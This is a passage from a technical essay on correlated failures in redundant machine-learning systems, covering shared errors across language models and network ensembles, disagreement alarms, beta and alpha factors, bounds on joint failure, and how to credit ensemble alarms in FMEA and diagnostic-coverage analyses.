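Comparing two models' answers would therefore expose about 40% of their joint failures on Helm and 58% on Hugging Face. The rates differ partly because most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options, while the Helm questions had four.

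Models from different companies are not necessarily different. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

They also estimated which characteristics go with shared mistakes. On Hugging Face, the agreement rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models with the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. It was about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while the same difference in accuracy added about 13.5. Strong models from different companies can therefore agree on more of their mistakes than weak models from the same company.

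Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of the accuracy effect, because they can make right answers look like shared errors. If 2% of the keys are wrong, they could account for a fifth of the apparent errors of a model that misses 10% of the questions, but only a twenty-fifth for a model that misses half. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors when rating job applicants, where errors were measured against human ratings.

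They also used one model's answers to grade the others, the same comparison an alarm makes. The grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had given the same ones. The overstatement was larger for models from the same developer or family as the grader.

### A poor vote can still be a sensitive alarm

Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions in the Colombian law test, where failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that improvements have to come from better models or access to reliable sources, not from consensus.

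The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since the group included models that were right less than 60% of the time. The vote did much better than the average member, which was right on about 75% of the questions. But an engineer who already knows which model is best has little reason to use the vote instead.

An alarm that sounded whenever the models disagreed would have caught at least 43 of the vote's roughly 48 errors, or about 90%. All 15 models were wrong on only five questions, so on the vote's other errors at least one model had the right answer.

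That alarm would have been too sensitive to be useful. The vote was right on about 257 questions, but all 15 models were right on only 95 of them, so the alarm would have sounded on the other 162, or 63% of the vote's correct answers. A rule that allowed a few models to disagree would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the errors on which most models gave the same wrong answer.

Choosing models from different companies might not help much. When the study grouped the models by how often they gave the same answers, the groups matched the models' ability rather than their developer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

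Some of the shared failures occurred because the models lacked the same information. Several of the hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the models hadn't been given, and others to court rulings from after their training. Adding another model that lacks this information would help little on such questions, but providing the relevant document could help all the models.

### Choosing models by how they write

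If developer names are a poor guide, engineers need another way to find models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a measure that uses only the models' answers to ordinary, open-ended prompts. They applied it to 38 models from 20 providers in three steps:

1. Collect repeated answers from every model to the same 100 prompts.
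2. Compress pairs of answers, separately and joined together. If the two answers compress to lengths $a$ and $b$, with $a \le b$, and the joined text compresses to length $c$, the distance between them is

$$d = \frac{c - a}{b}.$$

3. Shuffle the characters of each answer, repeat the calculation, and remove the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts predict.

If two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes and the two joined together compress to 1,600, their distance is 0.6. If they shared more structure, the joined text would compress further and the distance would be smaller. The shuffling removes the effects of length and character frequency, so the final score depends on how the texts are organised.

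On all ten benchmarks, pairs with higher scores tended to share fewer wrong answers, even after Tieman and Markou accounted for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. The effect was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Differences in meaning did not reliably predict shared wrong answers once accuracy was held fixed.

The measure also helped to choose ensembles. Tieman and Markou used it to pick the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible groups of five models. Each group answered by majority vote, and gave no answer if no three models agreed. The diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for random groups of similar ability.

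The diverse groups lost their advantage when at least four of the five members had to agree, as a stricter alarm might require. This test matters more for an alarm than majority voting does. The diverse groups avoided some errors only because they answered fewer questions, and the answers they did give were no more reliable. An engineer could get the same effect from an ordinary group by setting a stricter threshold.

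Tieman and Markou suggest that the effect is small partly because current models differ little from one another. Their benchmarks also had short, fixed answers, and they didn't test models that use tools or exchange messages.

### Different models with the same evidence

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) compared copies of one model with teams of different models. The models read a transcript from the card game Hanabi and had to work out which of two conventions each player used for interpreting hints. Because there were only two possible answers, three mistaken models always gave the same wrong answer.

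They expressed the result as an effective number of independent observers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln P(\text{all three wrong})}{\ln e},$$

where $e$ is the average error rate. Three independent observers would score 3, and three that always made the same mistakes would score 1. The table covers players who had received at least one hint, so that the transcript contained some evidence about them.

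| Three observers | Average error rate | All three wrong | Effective number of observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 15.8% | 1.64 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9.0% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 1.48 |
| Different models, Claude and GPT | 20% | 7.5% | 1.63 |

The copies of Opus were much more accurate than the copies of GPT-5.4-mini, but when one copy of Opus was wrong, the others usually were too. The mixed Claude team was less accurate on average than Opus but made fewer unanimous mistakes. Variety was worth some loss of accuracy here, at least for detecting errors. Including a model from a second developer made no further difference to the number of unanimous mistakes.

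All the teams read the same transcript, and the wording of the task caused some shared errors. When a player had received no hint, Opus chose the convention listed first 89% of the time. Beaumaster and Schrater then swapped the conventions' labels for half of the copies, so the copies no longer shared a preference, but the teams still did worse than they would have with independent errors. Varying a prompt can remove a bias caused by its wording, but it can't correct a misunderstanding of the evidence.

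### What forecasters share

The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, asked thousands of volunteers to predict world events. It randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and put some of them in teams whose members could see each other's forecasts. This design lets researchers separate the effects of a shared method from those of shared information. Beaumaster and Schrater used the tournament's records to compare how often people were wrong together.

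Once the difficulty of each question and the accuracy of each forecaster are accounted for, two forecasters with the same training were wrong together as often as two with different training (ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.996 to 1.006). Two members of the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people from different teams, and three members 1.21 times as often.

These forecasters' training taught them a way of making forecasts, which is closer to a neural network's architecture or training procedure than to its training data. A network gets most of its information from its training data, so members that share a dataset are more like teammates who read the same forecasts. If this comparison holds, giving members different data should do more to separate their failures than giving them different architectures or training procedures.

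The comparison is suggestive but far from proof. People may not have joined teams at random, so teammates could have been alike from the start. The extra shared errors within teams were also few compared with those that everyone shared. Across the whole tournament, three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters of the same accuracy would have been. Some questions were hard for everyone, whatever their team.

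### Different information and what it costs

Giving models different information makes their errors less correlated only if the difference matters to the task. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained eight models to predict house prices in California, leaving a different input out of each. Their errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, because the models shared most of the inputs, including useful ones. A second camera next to the first might likewise add little, since the same fog would hide the road from both.

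Larger differences between networks can lower the correlation between their errors further. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, separate training data lowered it more than a new architecture did, and views from different angles had the lowest correlations. But the networks trained on separate data were also less accurate, so their lower correlation didn't reliably reduce joint errors. Both networks in a pair were wrong on roughly 6.4% of letters instead of 6.5%, and on CIFAR-10 joint errors rose from about 22% to 26%.

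Dividing an existing dataset is therefore a poor way to obtain variety, because each member learns from less data. New data avoid that problem, particularly if they come from different places, sensors or annotators. A second group of annotators who know what a mobile crane is can correct a mistake that members trained from new seeds would all repeat. For a language model, the equivalent might be a separate set of documents, though this would not help if they repeated the first set's error.

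No study reviewed here compares seeds, architectures, data and sensors with equal resources while counting confident errors that all members share. The existing evidence favours using different data and information before adding more seeds, and using a different architecture when it is about as accurate as the original. Some loss of accuracy is acceptable if the system can respond safely to alarms and unanimous errors fall by enough to justify the extra false alarms. An engineer can check this by training both versions and counting unanimous errors and false alarms on the same labelled inputs.

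## Calculating what channels with dependent failures are worth

Counting unanimous errors on labelled data is the most direct way to measure how often an ensemble fails as a whole. Engineers often have less information, perhaps only each channel's error rate and the correlation between two channels, and must still judge how much the redundancy improves reliability. Reliability engineers have standard calculations for this, developed mainly for hardware.

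### Two channels with correlated errors

Suppose that two channels each fail with probability $p$. Their failure indicators each have variance $p(1-p)$, and the covariance of the two is the probability that both channels fail, minus $p^2$. The error correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the variance, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

The first term is the joint failure rate of independent channels, and the second is the excess due to correlation. With $p$ = 5% and $\rho$ = 0.6, which is close to the correlations measured for pairs of image classifiers, the two terms are 0.25% and 2.85%. Both channels fail on 3.1% of inputs, about 12 times as often as independent channels would.

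Dividing by $p$ gives the probability that the second channel fails when the first has failed:

$$p + \rho(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.57 = 0.62.$$

The second channel is therefore right on only 38% of the first channel's errors, compared with 95% if their errors were independent. An alarm triggered by disagreement between the channels detects that 38%, plus any errors on which they give different wrong answers.

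Correlation matters more as the channels improve. The table shows how often both fail.

| Each channel fails on | Independent | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.73% | 3.10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.60% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0011% | 0.010% | 0.060% |

Reducing each channel's error rate from 5% to 0.1% makes joint failures 2,500 times rarer if the channels are independent, but only about 52 times rarer if the correlation stays at 0.6.

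### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually express dependence as a beta factor. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, describe the standard version, which splits a channel's failure rate $\lambda$ into independent and common-cause failures:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{ind}} + \lambda_{\text{ccf}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda_{\text{ccf}}}{\lambda}.$$

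They give 1% to 10% as the usual range for well-designed redundant equipment.

If a common cause makes both channels in the example above fail on 3.06% of inputs, and each channel fails independently on 2% of the rest, then each fails on 5% of inputs and both fail on 3.1%. The common cause accounts for 61% of each channel's failures, so $\beta$ is about 0.61. This is slightly less than 0.62, the probability that the second channel fails when the first does, because a few of the joint failures are coincidences. When failures are rare, such coincidences almost disappear, and the beta factor, the error correlation and the probability of a second failure are nearly equal. An error correlation of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a beta factor far above the usual range.

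For networks, the beta factor is better at describing how often channels fail together than why they do. When solids disable two pressure sensors, an investigator can open the blocked tap and find them. It is much harder to tell whether two networks misread the same road sign because of their shared training data or by chance.

### Estimating beta from a scoring table

Industrial plants rarely have enough records of joint failures to measure beta, so engineers often estimate it from features of the design. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, covers several ways to do this, including the methods in IEC 61508 and one by Humphreys.

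Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, explain how Humphreys' method works. An engineer grades the design from A (worst) to E (best) on eight subjects, which include diversity, separation, safety culture and testing. Each grade earns a number of points. For separation, an A earns 2,400 and an E earns 8. Then

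$$\beta = \frac{\text{total points}}{51{,}000}.$$

The worst possible grades add up to 15,300 points and give a beta of 0.3, and the best give 0.001, so no grades can produce the 0.61 in the example. An engineer who used 0.3 would expect both channels to fail on about 1.6% of inputs, roughly half the actual rate.

Bao and colleagues found the table unsuitable for software too. They were analysing a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, in which eight processors run identical software, and they expected most software failures to be shared. They therefore widened the range to between 0.001 and 0.999 and gave more weight to diversity and human interaction. For failures of all eight processors, the hardware's beta was 0.045 under the original table, and the software's was 0.429 under the new one. Pairs of processors in the same division of the plant had a further software beta of 0.568, because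 different divisions may receive different inputs. Together, the two kinds of shared failure account for 99.7% of each processor's software failures.

Those results are plausible for identical software, but they rest on judgment. Bao and colleagues chose the range and weights of their new table to suit the system instead of fitting them to records of joint failures, and they call the table a preliminary solution.

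There is even less reason to trust such tables for networks trained on the same data. Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*, a summary of one part of the standard, describes the relevant annex as a method for "hardware-related common cause failures". Moving two networks to separate computers would improve their grade for separation, but wouldn't correct a mobile crane labelled as a truck in their shared training data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Technical measures can often deal with common causes of hardware and software faults. When components work as designed but still perform poorly, engineers can often reduce the influence of shared factors, for example by using different kinds of sensor, but can't eliminate it.

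Someone could write a table for networks, with questions about shared training data, annotators, pretrained backbones and cameras. The points it assigned would mean little until researchers had compared them with the measured joint failures of many ensembles. An engineer with suitable labelled data can skip the table and measure beta directly. A table would be most useful in conditions without labelled data, but nobody could check its accuracy there.

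### Why pairs don't settle the case for five members

Even a well-measured correlation leaves a five-member ensemble uncertain, because it describes only pairs. Suppose that each of five members fails on 5% of inputs and every pair fails together on 3.1%. At least three patterns fit those figures:

- **Moderately hard inputs.** All errors fall on 8.1% of inputs, and each member independently fails on 62% of those. All five fail together on 0.74% of inputs.
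- **Impossible inputs.** Every member fails on 3.06% of inputs, and each fails independently on 2% of the rest. All five fail together on 3.06% of inputs.
- **One member always right.** Exactly four members fail on 3% of inputs and exactly three fail on 4.3%, with the errors spread evenly among them. All five never fail together.

The third pattern would be bad for voting and ideal for detection. The majority would be wrong on 7.3% of inputs, more often than a single member, but whenever it was wrong, a correct member would disagree with it. A particular set of five networks could fail this way, but if an engineer draws the members at random from one process, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, the expected rate of unanimous failure must lie between the rates for the other two patterns.

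The letter networks trained by Gottschalk and colleagues fall between those limits. All five were wrong on about 4% of letters, whereas their error rate of about 9% and mean correlation of 0.67 would give 2.2% under the first pattern and 6.2% under the second.

Credit analysts face the same problem when they estimate how many borrowers will default together. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) uses a model in which all borrowers share a random default probability $Q$ and otherwise default independently. The moments of $Q$, which are the averages of $Q$, $Q^2$, $Q^3$ and so on, determine how likely any given number of borrowers are to default together. For an ensemble, the difficulty function $\theta$ takes the place of $Q$. Data on pairs of members give $E[\theta^2]$, but the rate at which all five members fail is $E[\theta^5]$, which can differ between difficulty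 functions that fit the same pair data. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) works out all the joint distributions that fit a given default rate and correlation when the borrowers are statistically interchangeable.

Lagos and Ávila show how much this can matter in engineering. They compared 31 failure models, one with independent failures and 30 from six families that allow simultaneous failures. They matched the families on the *pairwise beta factor*, the share of a component's failures caused by events that also disable a given other component. With 30 components and a pairwise beta of 50%, the first failure event disabled an average of 1.94 to 15.0 components, depending on the model.

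Their formulas also apply to five components. The table gives the share of one component's failures that disable all five, for three of the six families.

| Effect of a shared cause | Pairwise beta 5% | Pairwise beta 20% | Pairwise beta 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always disables every component | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Varies randomly in severity | 0.004% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Gives every component the same fixed chance of failing | 0.0006% | 0.16% | 6.3% |

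The first row is the ordinary beta-factor model. It is the most cautious choice, because five components can't all fail more often than two of them do. At a pairwise beta of 5%, it predicts 8,000 times as many complete failures as the last row.

### Counting how many members fail

Alpha factors supply the information that pairs leave out. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) defines $\alpha_j$ as the share of failure events that involve exactly $j$ of the $k$ components. In its example with four components, an analyst expects $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$ to be 0.950, 0.030, 0.015 and 0.005, and so expects one failure event in 200 to disable all four.

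That event counts as a failure for each of the four components, so it makes up a larger share of any one component's failures:

$$\frac{4\alpha_4}{\alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2 + 3\alpha_3 + 4\alpha_4} = \frac{0.020}{1.075} \approx 1.9\%.$$

For physical equipment, the difficulty is a lack of data. In the same example, the plant has recorded 36 failure events, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. The estimate of $\alpha_4$ ranges from about 0.1% to 2.5%, depending on the analyst's starting assumptions. Troffaes and colleagues call this variation "somewhat alarming" and recommend working with a range of starting assumptions.

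Engineers can collect far more data on networks. They can run five members on 10,000 labelled images and count how many members fail on each. If 1,000 images defeat at least one member and 300 defeat all five, $\alpha_5$ is 0.3. To assess an alarm, they would count only the common-mode confident errors.

### Bounds for incomplete data

If engineers can't measure joint failures, they may still be able to limit them. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, start from the most difficult input. If no input has a difficulty above $\theta_{\max}$, then

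$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] \le \theta_{\max}\,E[\theta].$$

For two versions from the same process, the joint failure rate is therefore at most $\theta_{\max}$ times the failure rate of one. If engineers also know the ratio $k$ between the highest and lowest difficulty, they can tighten the bound to $(k+1)^2/4k$ times the joint rate under independence. In about 3,000 programs written for one simple problem, difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, so two programs would on average fail together at most 17% more often than if they failed independently.

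If we know nothing about the difficulty, $\theta_{\max}$ could be 1 and a pair could be no better than a single version. Networks that differ only by seed are close to this case, because some images are misclassified by nearly every network researchers have tried.

Bounds are more useful when the two channels are of different kinds. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) examines a nuclear protection system with software in only one of its two channels. Engineers could estimate how often the hardware channel failed on each type of demand, but they had only an overall failure rate for the software. The paper therefore makes the cautious assumption that the software's failures were concentrated on the demands where the hardware was most likely to fail.

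The same method could apply to an ensemble backed up by radar. Suppose the ensemble silently misses 1% of objects. The radar misses 20% of objects in heavy rain, where 2% of objects appear, and 0.1% otherwise. If the two failed independently, both would miss about 0.005% of objects. In the worst case, all the ensemble's misses would happen in heavy rain, and both would miss 0.2%, which is 40 times as many. Calculating this bound requires no data on joint failures, but it assumes that the two fail independently within each kind of weather.

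### How much test data redundancy can save

If two channels fail independently, engineers can test each one to a modest standard and multiply the results. To work out how much test data this would save in automated driving, Gottschalk and colleagues first estimated how much it would take to show directly that a car's perception system is safer than human drivers, who in Germany in 2019 drove about 250 million kilometres per traffic death. The most favourable version of their calculation has four steps:

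1. One labelled video frame for every ten metres makes 25 billion frames per 250 million kilometres.
2. Suppose a test of $N$ kilometres produces no failures. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability per kilometre is below $p_{\text{tol}}$, engineers need $(1-p_{\text{tol}})^N \le 0.05$, which means that $N$ must be about $3/p_{\text{tol}}$. This triples the total to 75 billion frames.
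3. Requiring the car to be ten times as safe as people raises it to 750 billion.
4. Allowing perception to cause only half of the permitted deaths doubles it to 1.5 trillion.

Labelling that many frames would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output.

Suppose that two independent channels watch the road and the system fails only if both fail. The permitted failure probability, $p_{\text{tol}}$, is $2 \times 10^{-10}$ per kilometre, so each channel can have a failure probability of up to $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$. Testing each channel at slightly higher confidence takes about 261,000 kilometres. The two separate tests need about 52 million frames in total, nearly 29,000 times fewer than direct testing. Counting failures per frame instead of per kilometre would reduce the total to about 5 million.

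Even a slight correlation removes most of the saving. When $p$ is small, the joint-failure formula becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2.$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, the first term is much larger than the second, so each channel's failure probability must be below $100\,p_{\text{tol}}$. This reduces the required test data by a factor of at most 100, to 15 billion frames. Separate test sets and the higher confidence raise this to 37 billion. At a correlation of 0.6, the same calculation gives about 2.2 trillion frames, so testing the channels separately would take more data than testing the pair directly.

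To keep most of the saving, the correlation would have to be about as small as $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, or one in 70,000, and engineers would have to prove that it was. An estimate of a correlation near zero from $N$ trials has a margin of error of about $z/\sqrt{N}$, where $z$ depends on the confidence required. Setting this equal to $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$ gives

$$N \approx \frac{z^2}{p_{\text{tol}}}.$$

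At 95% confidence, $z^2$ is between 2.7 and 3.8, depending on the type of test, so showing that the correlation is low takes about as much data as the $3/p_{\text{tol}}$ needed to test the whole system. This is because the evidence for a low correlation is a lack of joint failures, the same rare events that a direct test counts.

Redundancy is therefore not a quicker way to prove near-perfect safety, much as Butler and Finelli argued for aviation software. But the members of ordinary ensembles fail together often enough for engineers to measure directly how often it happens.

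### The share of the possible gain that voting delivers

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, propose a measure of how much dependence costs in practice. Their *redundancy effectiveness* is the share of the gain expected under independence that majority voting actually delivers:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - \bar R}{R_{\text{indep}} - \bar R}.$$

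Here $\bar R$ is the average reliability of the single programs, $R_{\text{vote}}$ is the reliability of their majority vote, and $R_{\text{indep}}$ is the reliability the vote would have if the programs failed independently. Reliability is the share of problems on which all tests pass. To find $R_{\text{indep}}$, Nogueira and colleagues calculate the chance that a majority passes one test and raise it to the power of the number of tests. A value of 1 means voting achieves the full gain expected under independence, and a negative value means the vote is worse than the average program.

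Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. Among programs that passed three basic tests, average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. Effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so a vote among five programs that failed independently would have reached about 0.95.

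The table shows how effectiveness depended on what the programs had in common.

| Feature | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting style | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

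High effectiveness doesn't guarantee high reliability. No combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which scored 0.98. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues didn't test the largest models, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

A rough calculation for a deep ensemble gives a result close to that for programs from a single model. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% by averaging five networks. If the networks had failed independently, a majority of them would have been wrong on only about 7.6% of images. The ensemble therefore reduced the error rate by 3.1 percentage points out of a possible 14.6, an effectiveness of 0.21. The comparison is approximate because averaging isn't the same as voting.

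An alarm that compares two channels has a detection coverage of $(1-p)(1-\rho)$, counting only errors on which the other channel is right. Independent channels would give $1-p$, so the alarm keeps a fraction $1-\rho$ of that coverage, or 40% at a correlation of 0.6.

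## Crediting an ensemble in a failure mode and effects analysis

A coverage figure starts to affect a design when an engineer enters it in a hazard analysis, where it may justify leaving out another safeguard. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer must rate the alarm as a means of detection and decide which errors each row of the table covers, and deciding what the rows cover can matter more than the rating.

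### Detection and monitoring ratings

An FMEA team rates each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A lower detection rating means the failure is more likely to be caught. In an example from Quality Digest (2020), a manufacturer catches almost all the defects rated 3 before shipment and few of those rated 10. Multiplying the three ratings gives the *risk priority number*, which companies have used to decide what failures to deal with first.

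In a design FMEA, "detection" means finding the problem during development. *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), guidance from the German car industry's association, VDA, describes a supplement called FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response) for failures that occur once customers are using the product. FMEA-MSR replaces the occurrence and detection ratings with frequency and monitoring ratings, as Quality Training Portal explains. SAE International (2021) added the same two ratings to its own FMEA standard, J1739.

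An ensemble alarm that runs while a car is driving therefore belongs under monitoring. If an engineer lists it under detection during development, the table implies that the developer will find the errors before anyone drives the car. Many other industries use one table for both, and the examples below follow them in using "detection rating" for an alarm in operation.

The supplement also covers what the system does after an alarm. Suppose an alarm flags 180 of 300 errors, but the car can brake in time in only 150 of those cases. The alarm's detection coverage is 60%, but it prevents harm from only 50% of the errors. VDA adds that monitoring doesn't affect how often the failure occurs, so an alarm can't justify a better frequency rating.

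### Diagnostic coverage

Functional safety standards use a more precise measure. Schneider Electric's *DC* gives the definition of diagnostic coverage from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics:

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_D},$$

where $\lambda_D$ is the rate of dangerous hardware failures and $\lambda_{DD}$ is the rate of those that automatic tests detect. *Safety Mechanisms in ISO 26262* lists the bands that engineers use under ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles:

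| Diagnostic coverage | Band |
|---|---|
| Below 60% | None |
| 60% to below 90% | Low |
| 90% to below 99% | Medium |
| 99% or more | High |

A reviewer should check that a quoted percentage is diagnostic coverage. Analog Devices' *Diagnostics* discusses a requirement under IEC 61508 for a *safe failure fraction* of 90%. This measure also counts failures that are harmless even if undetected. If half of a component's failures are harmless and its diagnostics catch 80% of the rest, its safe failure fraction is 90%, but its diagnostic coverage is 80%.

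The definition counts only dangerous failures, which can greatly change an ensemble's coverage. Suppose that 60 of the 300 errors are missed pedestrians and the rest are harmless confusions between types of van. An alarm that flags 20 of the missed pedestrians and 160 of the van errors has 60% coverage of all errors but only 33% coverage of the dangerous ones.

Engineers normally calculate these figures with an FMEDA, an extended FMEA that combines hardware failure rates with the coverage of each diagnostic test. VDA considers the method of very limited use for pure software, because software has no standard failure probabilities. This is less of an obstacle for a neural network, since engineers can measure its error rate and the alarm's coverage on labelled data.

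The scope of the standard is a bigger problem, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) deals only with malfunctions and excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. A network that misreads a road sign while its hardware and code work as designed has not malfunctioned in this sense. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) treats such errors under a different standard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that are unsafe even without a malfunction.

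Burton keeps the term diagnostic coverage but applies it to the share of a given class of model errors that safeguards detect during operation. Detection coverage for an ensemble means nearly the same thing. The bands are a convenient scale for it, but an ensemble alarm doesn't meet a hardware requirement for medium coverage just because it catches 90% of errors in a test.

### An example with 10,000 inputs

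Suppose an engineer tests an ensemble of five networks on 10,000 labelled inputs. The averaged prediction is wrong on 300 of them, and a disagreement alarm flags 180 of those errors. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{180}{300} = 60\%, \qquad \text{silent failures} = \frac{120}{10{,}000} = 1.2\%.$$

The alarm also flags 500 correct answers, so only about one in four of its 680 alarms is justified. Of the 9,320 answers the system accepts, 1.3% are wrong.

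Another engineer might skip the test and multiply the members' error rates. If each member is wrong on 5% of inputs, this gives

$$0.05^5 \approx 0.0000003,$$

or about 3 in 10 million. In 10,000 inputs, we would expect 0.003 unanimous errors, which in practice means none. The test found 120 silent failures, so the multiplication is too optimistic by a factor of about 38,000.

The two figures don't count exactly the same events. Some of the 120 silent failures may be errors on which one member disagreed too weakly to trigger the alarm. The multiplication is therefore even less suitable, because it leaves out both the dependence between members and the alarm's threshold. An engineer who relied on the multiplication would give the alarm the best possible rating and might conclude that the vehicle doesn't need a radar.

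Even the measured coverage only just qualifies for the "low" band. With 300 errors, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 54% to 66%, so the true coverage could easily fall in the band that earns no credit.

### What each view would enter

An engineer who thinks disagreement deserves credit would enter the alarm as one control with 60% coverage. That entry describes the test fairly and does not require the independence assumption behind the 3 in 10 million figure.

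On the more cautious view, the credit depends on how the members' failures overlap. The engineer would use a lower confidence limit, about 55% here, and report coverage separately for each cause of error and each operating condition. The engineer would give no credit for errors that all the members confidently share.

A sceptic would first compare the disagreement alarm with an ordinary confidence threshold. If the threshold catches 175 of the 300 errors while raising the same number of alarms, replacing it with the disagreement alarm catches only five more. The sceptic would list only one alarm for the ensemble, since listing both would count many warnings twice.

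All three would accept that the tested system fails silently on 1.2% of inputs. They differ over which control to credit and whether the figure will hold elsewhere. The cautious entry is the most useful in a hazard analysis because it identifies the errors that need another safeguard. It can also include the sceptic's comparison against confidence.

### Splitting the row by cause

A single row for "ensemble gives wrong answer" combines errors the alarm usually catches with errors it can't catch. Suppose that 190 of the 300 errors in the example come from weaknesses that only some members have, and the alarm flags 180 of them, or about 95%. The other 110 come from wrong labels in the shared training data, and the alarm flags none of them.

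If the team gives the first group a detection rating of 3 and the second a 10, the average over all 300 errors is 5.6, which rounds to 6. The table compares the single row with two separate ones, using an illustrative severity of 9 and occurrence rating of 4 in every row.

| Row | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors together | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
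| Errors peculiar to some members | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Errors that all members share | 9 | 4 | 10 | 360 |

A company that acts only on numbers above 250 would take no action on the combined row. After the split, it would have to address the shared errors, even though the system and the test results are the same.

More generally, risk priority numbers can give the same score to failures of very different severity. Quality Digest compares a failure rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with one rated 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240, although the first can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance. The joint handbook of the American and German car industries has therefore replaced the number with an *action priority*. As VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) explains, teams look up this priority, which gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then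 detection.

The change makes it harder to offset a severe failure with a good detection rating, so both rows might now receive a high priority. Splitting them is still worthwhile because they need different remedies. Better members or a lower alarm threshold could reduce the errors in the first row, while those in the second need corrected labels or a safeguard that doesn't depend on those labels.

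Burton's method also requires a separate argument for each class of error. In an example analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton lists comparison with other sensors as a control for missed pedestrians, and plausibility checks or a detector of unfamiliar inputs as controls for false detections. For ordinary misclassifications, Burton enters "N/A" in the operating-time column, so the design has to rely on measures taken before release, such as balanced training data.

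The engineer must sort errors by cause without looking at whether the alarm sounded. Otherwise coverage is 100% in one row and zero in the other by definition, and these figures don't help predict how often the alarm will catch future errors. A person could examine each wrong answer, record a likely cause such as "wrong training label", "object too distant" or "class missing from training", and only then calculate how often the alarm caught each kind. Errors with no obvious cause need their own row, with whatever coverage the test supports.

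An FMEA also lists only the failures that somebody has thought of. VDA warns that the method leaves out unknown and unspecified states. For an ensemble, these may include the inputs on which all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. A table that looks complete therefore isn't evidence that the remaining errors are harmless.

### Evidence for a coverage figure

The alarm must use the same threshold in operation as in the test. A report that gives coverage at a sensitive threshold and false alarms at a relaxed one describes two different systems. The engineer should choose the threshold on one set of data, measure coverage on another, and repeat the measurement after retraining any member.

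Coverage also needs a separate figure for each operating condition. Suppose that the 10,000 inputs in the example include 1,000 from rainy nights.

| Condition | Inputs | Errors | Errors flagged | Coverage | Silent failures per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 9,000 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 0.6% |
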